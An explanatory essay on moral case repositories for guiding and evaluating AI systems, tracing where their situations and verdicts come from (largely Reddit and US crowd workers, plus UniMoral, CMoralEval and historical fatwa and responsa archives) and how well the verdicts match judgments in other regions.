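# The cultural origins of moral cases used to guide AI worldwide

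## What is a moral case repository, and how does it guide an AI system?

A moral case repository is a collection of situations, each with a judgment of what would be acceptable. Developers use it to guide, train or test an AI system. The idea comes from law, medicine and moral philosophy, where people have long reasoned from past cases as well as from rules. The origin of the cases matters because people worldwide use the same few AI assistants, and a judgment that seems obvious in one society can seem odd or even cruel in another.

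A *case* is a described situation that calls for a moral judgment, or for a decision about how an AI should respond. Here is an invented example: "My mother is 79 and can't manage her stairs any more. She wants to move in with me. I have a spare room, but I don't want her there. Am I wrong to say no?" The *verdict* is the judgment recorded for the case. It may concern the person ("refusing is acceptable") or the AI ("the AI should ask about the mother's health before it answers"). One judgment doesn't determine the other, since someone who finds the refusal shameful may still think a chatbot shouldn't say so. A *precedent* is a past case whose verdict helps to decide a new, similar case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay comparing AI models with judges, adopts an old dictionary definition in which a precedent can serve later cases as an example or as a rule.

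The main alternative to a case repository is a list of written principles, which developers often call a constitution. Caputo argues that a model instructed to be fair relies on roughly what "fair" meant in its training text. A set of decisions that people considered fair gives the model something more specific to extrapolate from, and helps its developers predict what it will do. Cases also require less agreement. Two people who can't agree on how much children owe their parents might still agree that this particular child should at least help to find a ground-floor flat. Caputo concedes that a model still relies on its prior understanding to work out what the cases have in common, so cases reduce the room for interpretation but don't eliminate it.

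### Building a repository

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a four-step process for building a case repository and tried it on requests for legal advice. The mother's case shows how the same steps might apply to family duties.

The builders begin with *seed cases*, a small set of questions someone might ask an AI that involve conflicting values. Feng and colleagues gathered 33, many of them from an online forum. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its players' data. Another, which appears on the University of Washington project's website, came from a tenant whose guest had hit him and refused to leave. The question about the mother would become a seed case, perhaps with a few identifying details removed.

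The seed cases then go to workshops with experts. Groups of three or four lawyers and law students, all from the US or the UK, reviewed the cases alongside five ready-made types of AI response: a warning that the question breaks the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. The experts chose the responses they would be comfortable with a member of the public receiving, and explained which features of the case influenced their choice. Feng and colleagues call these features *key dimensions*. For the game company, they included whether any players were children and which states' privacy laws applied. According to the poster by Feng and colleagues, six workshops with 20 experts produced 28 dimensions. For the mother, a nurse might ask how ill she is and whether she can pay for help at home, while a priest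 might ask what she gave up to raise the child.

A language model then writes variations of each case. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a seed case, one dimension and a number *n*, which sets how many variations it writes and how finely they differ. With *n* = 3 and the dimension "ad providers' data collection practices", GPT-4 wrote one version in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect data and keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company. For the mother, the dimension "other children" might yield an only child, a brother abroad, and a sister nearby who has already offered a room. This method takes little effort, but details the builders did not think to vary stay the same, so one forum post can turn into dozens of entries that all include the same spare room.

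In the last step, members of the public rate each of the five responses to a case from 1 to 5 on three questions: how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also repair variations that make no sense, which then go back for rating. Feng and colleagues had not yet settled how many ratings are enough, and the University of Washington site describes the public ratings as a pilot. Caputo, in a passage from 2024, adds that nobody had yet used the approach to train a language model. The process is therefore best treated as an unfinished design with its early steps worked out.

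### Three uses

A repository can guide a system when a question arrives. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) built a three-stage procedure for this: retrieve, select and decide. They applied it to removing forum comments and rating the toxicity of posts, where it matched the decisions of four out of five groups better than written rules did. The procedure is not specific to those tasks.

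Retrieval works by text similarity. An embedding model turns every case into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of a new case **x** and a stored case **y** is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

cos(**x**, **y**) = (**x** · **y**) / (‖**x**‖ ‖**y**‖),

which equals 1 when the directions coincide. Chen and Zhang retrieved the 15 stored cases closest to the new one.

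Similar wording does not make a case relevant. A story about a mother who wants the spare room for Christmas may share most of its vocabulary with the case above but have no bearing on it. In the selection stage, a language model (or a person) therefore compares the new case with each retrieved case separately and marks the retrieved case as relevant or not. This is probably the most delicate stage for moral questions, since disputes such as family quarrels rarely depend on only one or two factors. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025), an experiment with synthetic credit card applications, found that language models could reason from cases when few factors were involved but had trouble as the number grew.

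The decision is then a simple vote. If the model marks six of the 15 cases as relevant, and four of those have the verdict "acceptable" and two "wrong", the answer is "acceptable". In a tie, the answer is the verdict of the closest case among the tied options. If the model marks no case as relevant, all 15 are treated as tied, so the answer is the verdict of the closest one. The procedure therefore always returns a verdict, even when no case in the repository fits well.

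A looser design places the precedents in the model's prompt and leaves the decision to the model. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how precedents affect a model's decisions on borderline requests, such as a refund for a holiday flat where the hot water ran out after ten minutes. Each request came with three near-copies and their recorded decisions. When the researchers changed only those decisions from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39 percentage points. An instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect but did not remove it. Three of the six Claude and GPT models also followed the recorded decisions, but the other three, including the largest of each family, did not.

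The facts of the old cases also affected the models' decisions, in a direction a designer might not expect. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after reading precedents with a strong claim than after reading precedents with a weak one. A complaint about ten minutes of hot water looks minor beside a flat with no water at all. Refunds are very different from filial duty, but if the pattern carries over, a repository full of cases about abandoned, bedridden parents could make refusing to house a frail parent look mild, whatever the recorded verdicts.

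Cases can also serve as training examples. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes how the Delphi project trained a dedicated model on moral judgments from crowd workers. The verdicts then shape the model itself, and nobody can point to the precedent behind a given answer. A repository that stays outside the model is easier to inspect and correct, and Feng and colleagues see an advantage in being able to use the same collection with several models.

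Finally, cases can test a model. ETHICS, a set of curated dilemmas that *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* also discusses, measures how well a model's judgments match human ones. A test doesn't need a single right answer for each case. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) uses 500 public dilemmas and compares the marking criteria that people wrote for them with criteria from models. A test with fixed verdicts, however, marks the model against those verdicts. If the recorded verdict is that refusing the mother is acceptable, a model that judges the refusal to be wrong loses a point, even if most people in the user's town would agree with the model.

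### Four points where culture enters

The *provenance* of a case is the record of who lived or invented the situation, who described it, who judged it, and in what language. Culture can influence a case at each of these points, and a repository can represent many cultures at one point and few at another.

Culture enters a repository first through the situations people record, because people ask about what they find doubtful. Where nearly everyone takes a parent in, or nearly everyone lives apart, people may rarely ask whether to give a parent the spare room. The hard case there may instead be a brother who moved the mother into a care home without asking the family. If the repository lacks that case, Chen and Zhang's rule will still produce a verdict on it from the closest stored text.

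Whoever describes a case chooses which facts to include. The invented case mentions stairs and a spare room, but not whether the writer is the eldest son, whether the mother sold her land to pay for his schooling, or what the neighbours will say. A reader who thinks the duty falls on the eldest son cannot judge the case properly without knowing whether the writer is one, and no retrieval system can match on a fact that nobody wrote down. How a case is told also affects the judgment, even when the facts stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had a model retell each from a different point of view, such as the third person. The retelling changed 24.3% of the verdicts of four language models. Small edits, such as a different time of day, changed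 7.5%, which is roughly how often the models disagreed with themselves when asked twice. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones.

The verdict also depends on who gives it. One group of raters can judge a text about the mother "acceptable" while another judges the same text "wrong", and the average of their ratings may not reflect either group's view. Under a voting rule, the raters' verdicts directly determine the system's answers, and the refund experiments suggest that some models will follow those verdicts even without such a rule.

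The language in which a person or a model reads a case also matters. A translated case keeps its situation but may lose the weight of a word such as "duty", and the language can shift a model's answers. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Claude moved further toward collectivist values, which put the group before the individual, when the prompt was in the user's own language than when an English prompt named the same country. Naming the country had a large effect in all three models tested.

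### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Most participants in psychological research come from populations that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which psychologists abbreviate as WEIRD. The term is a useful warning that findings may describe only these populations, but it is coarse because it groups together places as different as Texas and Sweden.

Researchers who want finer groups usually sort people by language or by country. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on the cultural abilities of language software and found that the makers of cultural datasets rely more on rough proxies for culture than on established frameworks from social science. Language is popular partly because every message is written in one, while users seldom mention their customs or beliefs. But people who share a language can differ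 in culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) adds that people who share a culture may speak several languages.

Countries have some claim to be treated as cultural units, because schools, laws and media shape values and mostly stop at the border. Still, many borders were drawn without regard for the peoples who lived there. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) gives the example of Nigeria, which Britain formed in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Its analysis of 558 studies found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries rather than between them. Those studies used one questionnaire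 framework, which began with values at work, so the split could be different for verdicts on moral cases. It probably also depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, which draws on survey data from 88 countries, found larger differences between societies over religion and sexuality than over economic values.

*On “Nationology”* reports that nations capture most of the variation in values once researchers average individuals into towns and regions. This is consistent with the 80% figure, because averaging cancels out most of the differences between people in the same town. Suppose countries account for 20% of the variation between individuals, towns within countries for 5%, and personal differences for the remaining 75%. If researchers average 100 people in each town, the personal part shrinks to 0.75%, and countries account for 20 / 25.75,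 or about 78%, of the remaining variation.

A person's country can therefore be a poor guide to their verdict, even if it is a fair guide to the average verdict there. A case repository might correctly record that most people in a country think the mother should have the spare room, and still be wrong about what a large share of users there think when they ask about their own families.

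## Where do the cases in existing collections come from?

Many of the moral cases in published AI collections began as posts on Reddit, an American discussion website, or as short texts written by paid workers in English-speaking countries. Exceptions include one large collection from China. Even where researchers have gathered verdicts in several languages, the situations can be translated from American or European ones.

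### From an ethics board to an internet forum

SIROCCO, an early case-based program that the computer scientist Bruce McLaren described in 2003, took its cases from the published decisions of the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. The board wrote up engineers' dilemmas without names and judged them against the society's code of ethics. McLaren's project then rewrote the cases in a restricted form of English, as lists of facts in chronological order. Given a new case, SIROCCO retrieved past cases and sections of the code that might apply, and left the decision to a person. Its cases all came from one board in one profession and one country, but an engineer elsewhere who disagreed with a verdict would at least know who had reached it.

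The collections that researchers built for language models are far larger, and it is much harder to tell whose verdicts they contain. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) took its cases from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. It collected 32,766 posts from late 2018 and early 2019, along with 626,714 verdicts from the comments. The median post has only eight verdicts. In one post, the writer had closed the door on an insurance salesman before he could speak. All seven users who gave a verdict blamed the salesman, but nobody recorded where those users lived.

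Scruples also contains 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the titles of such posts. For each pair, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, chose the less ethical action. The main paper gives no nationality for these workers or for the forum's users. Lourie and colleagues vetted the workers with a statistical method that scores people by how well they agree with one another. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it might also make a careful worker with unusual moral views look unreliable. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

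*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) reused the titles of about 30,000 posts from the same forum. It added 32,000 titles from another Reddit forum, r/confessions, 30,000 sentences from a corpus of short everyday stories, and 12,000 headlines from *Dear Abby*, an American advice column. One headline, "Gentle Nudge Has Not Worked to Dislodge Mom From House", resembles the invented case of the mother and the spare room, but in the headline the mother has already moved in and her presence is the problem.

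Crowd workers saw one such line at a time and wrote between one and five "rules of thumb" about it, as if they were explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. They wrote 292,000 rules in total. One example of a good rule in the instructions is that it is usually fine not to tip cashiers in shops, which is worth writing down only where people tip some staff and not others. Workers also estimated what share of "people" would agree with a rule, but the question didn't specify which people.

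Forbes and colleagues restrict their study to English-speaking cultures in North America, and note that the acceptability of a kiss on the cheek as a greeting may vary drastically elsewhere. Of their 137 workers, 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years and 89% identified as white. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the annotators were US residents. Neither paper gives the workers' nationalities, but for a question about moral norms, ten years in a country may matter more than nationality. Galarnyk and colleagues had to ask the dataset's creators for the workers' details because the public version leaves them out, so developers who download it have no record of who made the judgments.

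### How the same posts reach several collections

The largest of these English collections, the Commonsense Norm Bank, is mostly a compilation of others. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, assembled its 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations to train the Delphi model. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to their work, found that every component of the Norm Bank came partly or wholly from Reddit. Posts from r/AmItheAsshole make up much or all of the components Scruples, Social Chemistry 101, and Moral Stories, which takes its material from Social Chemistry 101. For the components with information about annotators, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and in the US.

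A single quarrel about a wedding invitation could thus enter the Norm Bank by three routes, with different workers commenting on it each time. The judgments are real, but they cover a smaller number of independent situations, so a developer who combined several of these collections for variety would get less of it than the totals suggest. Jiang and colleagues compare their method to a proposal by the philosopher John Rawls, which they interpret as finding patterns in the moral opinions of a wide range of people. That comparison is weak because the workers came mostly from one country.

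The ETHICS dataset has a slightly broader base. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, collected more than 130,000 examples from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote most of them, and other workers relabelled them. About 11,000 longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. For one part of the dataset, workers had to judge which of two situations was more pleasant from the point of view of a typical person from the US.

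Hendrycks and colleagues also had annotators in India judge the test set for everyday morality, and they matched 93.9% of the labels. This high figure is hard to interpret because of how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the cases. They threw out scenarios on which their workers disagreed, avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, and kept a forum story only if it had at least 100 votes, with at least 95% for the same verdict. People in three rich English-speaking countries hardly differ on the cases that remain, and many of these are probably uncontroversial in India too. We can therefore learn little from the figure about the cases that a chatbot's users are likely to find difficult.

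### How American is Reddit?

Since so many situations come from Reddit, it matters where its users live. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) cites Reddit's own figures for the last quarter of 2024, when it averaged 48.0 million daily users in the United States and 53.7 million in the rest of the world. The American share was therefore about 47%. Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, attributes 48% of visits to the United States, 6.4% to the United Kingdom and 6.3% to Canada, for a total of about 61%.

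A slight majority of Reddit's users live outside the US, so it would be wrong to treat every post as American. But these figures cover the whole site, including people who only read and forums in other languages. People write and vote on r/AmItheAsshole in English, so a larger share of them than of Reddit users overall probably live in English-speaking countries. The figures are also about six years newer than the posts in Scruples. And voters from Delhi or Manila would not be representative of their cities, because they read English comfortably and like to judge strangers' disputes.

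Feng and colleagues' small legal repository has a similar origin. Many of its 33 seed cases came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum for legal questions. The automatic variations kept the American setting, and GPT-4's three versions of the mobile game case all describe a nationwide business. Even if a builder varied the company's location, the experts' interest in state privacy laws would lead the builder to choose states like California and Texas rather than countries like Kenya and South Korea.

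### Native verdicts on imported situations

For UniMoral, presented in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) collected *native judgments* in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Speakers of each language judged cases that they read in that language, but the cases were all originally in English.

Kumar and Jurgens started with 16 dilemmas from three psychological tests of moral reasoning. Two of the tests are by American psychologists, Lawrence Kohlberg and James Rest, and the third is by a German, Georg Lind. The best-known dilemma is Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who considers stealing a drug for his dying wife because he can't afford it. In another, a school board must divide its money between special education and a programme for gifted pupils. Kumar and Jurgens then used Llama, a language model from the American company Meta, to write nine new scenarios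 modelled on each dilemma, each driven by a different factor, such as emotions, legality or sacred values. This gave 144 scenarios, and a companion study used another set of 144.

The remaining 200 situations came from five Reddit forums. Kumar and Jurgens extracted about 400,000 posts, took a random 10,000, sorted them by topic into 200 clusters and kept the most central post of each. Llama rewrote the posts in a standard form and supplied two possible actions for each. The clustering ensures variety, but only among the topics people bring to those forums.

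Each language therefore has the same 288 + 200 = 488 situations, which a program translated from English and people then checked. In one Chinese example, a police officer, still called Kevin, has orders to arrest his cousin. Unlike English, Chinese has different words for different kinds of cousin. The translation uses the word for a father's brother's son in the story and a word for another kind of cousin in the list of actions. This difference could affect the verdict of a reader who thinks that duties to relatives depend on the line of descent.

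The judges came from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. Three people judged each situation in each language, which makes 1,464 judgments per language and 8,784 in all by the count in the paper's appendix, though its main text gives 5,256. Three is a small number from which to infer a community's view. Suppose that 60% of Hindi speakers favour one of the two actions. The probability that at least two of three randomly chosen judges pick the other one is

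3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

so the majority verdict would misrepresent the community about a third of the time. The data are better suited to comparing languages across hundreds of cases than to settling any single case.

The Arabic and Hindi situations in UniMoral are translations, and only the verdicts on them are native. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, nevertheless describe UniMoral as natively available in all six languages. When they found that models did best on it in English, they concluded that translation could not be the main reason. Given the translated situations, that conclusion doesn't follow from UniMoral alone. A collection like this can record how Hindi speakers judge the Heinz dilemma, but not which dilemmas they would have raised themselves.

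### A collection built in China

*CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) began with Chinese situations. Its main source was *Observations on Morality*, a Chinese state television programme that interviews ordinary people, public figures and controversial personalities about moral experiences in their lives. The researchers used the published introductions to 833 episodes from a three-year period. They added 229 examples of moral failings from academic papers and from newspapers such as the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*.

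ChatGPT 3.5 helped turn this material into test questions by writing three short scenes from each introduction or example. The researchers' annotators picked out the people involved and the rule of behaviour that applied to each. ChatGPT turned plain scenes into dilemmas by adding a tempting reason to break the rule. Every question has three options: one morally right, one morally wrong, and one that merely continues the story. Yu and colleagues made four versions of each question template, written from the point of view of either a participant or a bystander and asking for either the most or the least appropriate option. The 7,597 templates make 30,388 questions.

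Fifteen senior university students annotated the cases, and three experts reviewed the annotations. The students applied five principles that Yu and colleagues had drawn from Confucian and other traditional Chinese culture: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation. An action that violates any of them counts as wrong. By that standard, refusing to give a frail mother the spare room would presumably be wrong because it violates filial piety, whatever the students thought of the particular family. The verdicts are Chinese in the sense that Chinese researchers chose the principles and students applied them, but they aren't a survey of what people in China think.

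The situations are also selected before they reach a collection. People post on a forum because they are in doubt or want support, whereas editors choose a television story because they think it will interest or instruct viewers. The subjects differ as a result. In CMoralEval, 43% of the questions concern professional ethics and only 12% concern family morality, although a question can belong to more than one category. Li and colleagues compared the collection with posts from r/AmItheAsshole and found that conflicts on the forum were mostly within families, while those in CMoralEval were mostly with institutions. This difference may come entirely from comparing an advice forum with a programme about public morals, so it does not show that Chinese people worry less about their families.

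For their comparison, Li and colleagues selected 1,048 of the Chinese cases and rewrote them as first-person stories ending with the forum's question, each with a verdict for or against the narrator. This made the two sets comparable, but it also gave the Chinese cases the form of a Reddit post, in which one party tells the story and strangers decide whether that party is to blame. A family elder or a mediator might instead ask how the two sides could be reconciled, and a verdict for or against the narrator can't record the answer.

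| Collection | Source of situations | Who described them | Who judged them | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIROCCO | Dilemmas of US engineers | The ethics board, then McLaren's project | The ethics board | English |
| Scruples | r/AmItheAsshole | Forum users | Forum users and crowd workers, nationality not given in the main paper | English |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Two Reddit forums, a story corpus, a US advice column | Forum users, story writers and headline writers | 137 crowd workers, all US residents | English |
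| ETHICS | Crowd workers' ideas and a Reddit forum | Crowd workers and forum users | Workers in the US, Canada and Great Britain, and forum voters | English |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Earlier datasets, all partly or wholly from Reddit | Mainly forum users and crowd workers | Crowd workers, overwhelmingly white and in the US where known | English |
| Legal repository of Feng and colleagues | 33 legal questions, many from r/legaladvice | Forum users, then GPT-4 | 20 legal experts from the US and UK, with a pilot of public ratings | English |
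| UniMoral | Three psychological tests and five Reddit forums | Psychologists and forum users, then Llama | Three Prolific participants per situation in each language | Written in English, judged in six languages |
| CMoralEval | Chinese television, newspapers and academic papers | Chinese media and scholars, then ChatGPT 3.5 and student annotators | 15 students and three experts, using set principles | Chinese |

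Reddit supplied situations for six of the eight collections. Researchers at the University of Washington built four of the eight (Scruples, Social Chemistry 101, the Norm Bank and the legal repository), three of them with the nearby Allen Institute for AI, so the habits of a few research groups may partly explain the pattern. None of the builders set out to gather situations in Africa, South Asia, the Middle East or Latin America.

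### Older archives of cases

Courts outside the West also judge by precedent, so the method itself is not just a Western habit. Feng and colleagues come close to calling it one when they write that mainly Western legal systems practise case law. They rightly call for future workshops with experts in other legal traditions, but their description is too simple. Courts in India, Nigeria and Malaysia follow binding precedents, a practice they took over from British rule, while courts in France and Germany start from written codes. British courts were also not the only source of reasoning from cases outside the West.

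In Islamic law, a *fatwa* is a scholar's answer to a question about what the law requires or permits. Unlike a court's judgment, it isn't binding, and the questioner may ask another scholar. Jurists have collected these answers for centuries. Around 1500, al-Wansharisi, a scholar in Fez, compiled thousands from North Africa and Muslim Spain. In the Ottoman Empire, the chief mufti's clerks rewrote questions in a standard form, replacing real names with stock ones such as Zeyd and Hind, so that he could often answer with just "yes" or "no". The resulting records resemble a modern case repository, with real situations stripped of identifying details and paired with an authority's verdict.

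Jewish law has a similar literature, the *responsa*, in which rabbis answer questions from individuals and communities. In the early Middle Ages, Jews in North Africa and Spain sent their questions to the heads of the academies in what is now Iraq. The genre later flourished in Europe too, so it isn't neatly Western or non-Western. In a responsum, the rabbi usually gives reasons and discusses earlier authorities, which makes it more useful as a precedent than a vote without reasons. Researchers in Israel began to put the responsa on a computer in the 1960s, long before anyone proposed using old cases to guide language models, and the Responsa Project at Bar-Ilan University now lets users search tens of thousands of them.

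Imperial China had a secular counterpart. Officials worked from a penal code but also argued by analogy from earlier decisions. The *Conspectus of Penal Cases*, an 1834 compilation, contained more than 5,000 of these decisions.

These archives could supply situations that no English-language forum contains, along with some of the facts that local judges thought relevant. Chen and Zhang's retrieval procedure would in principle work on them with an embedding model that handles their languages well. The verdicts are harder to use, because nearly all come from learned men who were applying religious or imperial law, often in societies that accepted slavery, and they don't represent what Muslims, Jews or Chinese people believe today. Scholars of different Islamic schools also answered the same question differently, so a builder who kept one verdict per case would have to choose a school. And a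 user in Cairo who asks a chatbot about her mother may or may not want a religious ruling.

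## Whose judgments do the recorded verdicts match?

Most people in Nairobi or Lima may agree with a verdict recorded in the United States. To find out, researchers have to show people elsewhere the same cases and compare the answers. The few who have done so mostly found substantial agreement. Agreement looks weaker in some regions, but there is too little data from those regions to tell how much weaker.

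### Volunteers re-judge an American collection

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, tested Social Chemistry 101, the collection whose annotators were all US residents. They put 300 of its items on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. Each item briefly described an action, such as "telling a woman what to do". The 612 volunteers gave 11,294 ratings on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers sorted the volunteers into cultural regions by the country where they had lived longest, averaged each region's ratings of each item, and correlated these averages with the original labels. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship.

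The correlation between volunteers' judgments and the American labels was 0.76 for English-speaking countries and 0.75 for the "Confucian" region, which includes China, Japan and South Korea. It was 0.65 for Protestant Europe, 0.54 for the African-Islamic region and 0.45 for Latin America. East Asian volunteers matched the labels better than Germans and Swedes did, so this isn't a simple split between the West and everyone else.

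The original annotators had expected each of the 300 items to divide the public about evenly. This makes the test much harder than the one Indian annotators took with ETHICS, which left out disputed cases. Agreement is probably higher across all of Social Chemistry 101 than on these items.

However, a correlation ignores differences in overall strictness. If Brazilians rated every action one point more harshly than Americans, the correlation would still be perfect, but Brazilians would call many actions "bad" that Americans call "okay". A repository that records only "acceptable" or "wrong" would give Brazilians the wrong verdict on all of those actions.

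The volunteers also weren't typical of their countries. They read English and had chosen to take a test advertised with the question "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" After each answer, the website showed them how an AI and other people from their country had responded, which may have influenced their later answers.

### Correcting for noisy averages

The regions supplied very different amounts of data. English-speaking countries gave 8,289 ratings, or about 28 per item. Latin America gave 281, about what 15 people would produce at the study's average rate. Santy and colleagues define that region as stretching from Mexico to Argentina and including the Philippines. An average of a few ratings depends heavily on who happened to answer, and this noise lowers a correlation even when two populations hold the same opinions.

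The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the averages' reliability, *R*:

corrected *r* = *r* / √*R*, where *R* = *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α).

Here *k* is the number of ratings per item, and α measures how well individual raters in a region agree, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Santy and colleagues report an α of 0.51 for English-speaking countries and 0.33 for Latin America. They don't correct their correlations for noise, so the corrected values below are new calculations from their published figures.

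Assuming one rating per item, as 281 ratings for 300 items might suggest, produces an impossible correlation for the African-Islamic region. *R* then equals α, which is only 0.20 for that region, so the correlation becomes 0.54 / √0.20 = 1.21, above the maximum of 1. The same assumption makes the gap between the Latin American and English-speaking correlations seem to disappear, because the first becomes 0.45 / √0.33 = 0.78 and the second becomes 0.77.

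The assumption must be wrong in any case, because α can only be calculated if several people rated the same item. The paper's significance tests show roughly how much the ratings overlapped. A correlation's p-value depends only on the size of the correlation and the number of items, so the number of items can be calculated from the p-value and the correlation. Latin American volunteers seem to have rated only about 56 of the 300 items, with about five ratings per item. For them, *R* = (5 × 0.33) / (1 + 4 × 0.33) = 0.71, and the corrected correlation is 0.45 / √0.71 = 0.53.

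| Region | Ratings | Items covered (estimate) | Agreement (α) | Published correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 290 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Confucian | 528 | 85 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 65 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Latin American | 281 | 56 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

On these estimates, the African-Islamic region is almost level with the English-speaking countries, while Latin America remains well behind. Both results are uncertain because there are so few items. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.76 for the corrected Latin American value and from about 0.46 to 0.94 for the African-Islamic one. The published figures also depend on how volunteers are grouped. When Santy and colleagues grouped them by where they lived at the time instead of where they had lived longest, the Latin American correlation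 rose from 0.45 to 0.54, and that of Orthodox Europe fell from 0.56 to 0.47.

The comparison between native and non-native English speakers uses far more data. The correlation was 0.76 for native speakers and 0.62 for non-native speakers, who gave 2,157 ratings. The same correction changes these to about 0.77 and 0.67, so noise explains only part of the gap. Some of the rest may be cultural, but some could come from people misreading short English phrases with no context.

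More ratings per item would settle much of this. Social Chemistry 101 already includes 400 rules with 50 American ratings each, a subset that Galarnyk and colleagues used. If 50 Latin Americans rated each of these rules, their average ratings would have a reliability of about 0.96 even with an α of 0.33, so the correction would hardly matter.

### Chinese and American rules for the same situations

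Researchers can also compare what people in two countries have already written about similar situations. CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (*Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*, 2023) translated the situations in Social Chemistry 101 and searched for similar questions on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer website. They matched 3,069 situations by text similarity. The language model GPT-3 then extracted rules of behaviour from the most popular answer to each Chinese question, picked the rule most relevant to the American one, and labelled the two as agreeing, contradictory or unrelated. Three people who had each spent at least ten years in both cultures checked the results and corrected 38.1% of the labels.

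In the final data, 35% of the pairs agree, 14% contradict each other and 51% are unrelated. The unrelated pairs provide little evidence about culture, because many are bad matches or cases where the Chinese answer didn't address the American rule. Among the pairs that can be compared, 1,059 (about 71%) agree and 432 contradict each other.

The conflicts are hard to attribute to nationality. In one pair, the American rule is that it's wrong to be a "tattle-tale", while the Chinese rule is that it isn't wrong to report a classmate who cheats. Many American parents would agree with the Chinese rule. The researchers also defined contradiction broadly. An example in their instructions to GPT-3 contrasts the American rule that you should attend a friend's wedding with a Chinese rule that the friend will understand if you can't, and two guests from the same town could easily differ on that. CH-Wang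 and colleagues acknowledge that a single culture can contain conflicting norms, but they don't report how often two American rules for the same situation contradict each other. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 29% is a difference between countries.

Contradictions were slightly more common in situations involving separation, family discord or lost family ties. This fits the idea that Chinese norms distinguish more sharply between relatives and outsiders, but the correlations were only 0.06 or 0.07. Correlations this small are very weak evidence that a case like the mother and the spare room is somewhat more likely than others to divide the two countries.

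The most popular answer on Zhihu is also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese opinion. More than 80% of the site's users have a degree, and the site has to censor some content. The search also started from American situations, so it excluded Chinese questions with no American counterpart.

### The same stories in other countries

Reddit dilemmas would be good material for a direct comparison, since so many collections contain them. UniMoral comes closest to one, with 200 Reddit dilemmas that people judged in six languages. Kumar and Jurgens found that the reasons people gave differed by language. For example, sacred values mattered more to Arabic and Hindi speakers, and politeness mattered more to Chinese speakers. But people can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so these differences don't show how often the groups would disagree about a case.

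With only three judges per language, counting how often the majority verdicts in two languages coincide would be misleading. As in the earlier example of the Hindi speakers, if 60% of a community favour one action, a panel of three has a 0.352 chance of favouring the other. If a second community has the same 60% majority for the same action, panels from the two would agree only 0.648² + 0.352² = 54% of the time. A researcher could easily mistake this for a deep moral divide between communities with the same split of opinion.

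*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a larger survey of Reddit posts, designed for between 1,080 and 2,160 people. Participants can come from other countries but must be fluent in English. The survey can therefore show whether new judges agree with the forum verdicts, but not what people who read no English would think.

Two smaller studies each tested everyday American stories in one other country. In *HistoiresMorales*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) translated Moral Stories, the collection derived from Social Chemistry 101, into French. Four French annotators then checked whether the norms in 500 entries suited France, and for 98% of the entries no more than one annotator objected. Most of these stories are easy to judge. In one, a man either answers his parents' call and promises to ring back later, or ignores it and goes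 to a bar. Americans and French people could agree about nearly all such stories and still disagree about harder questions, such as whether he has to move his mother into his home.

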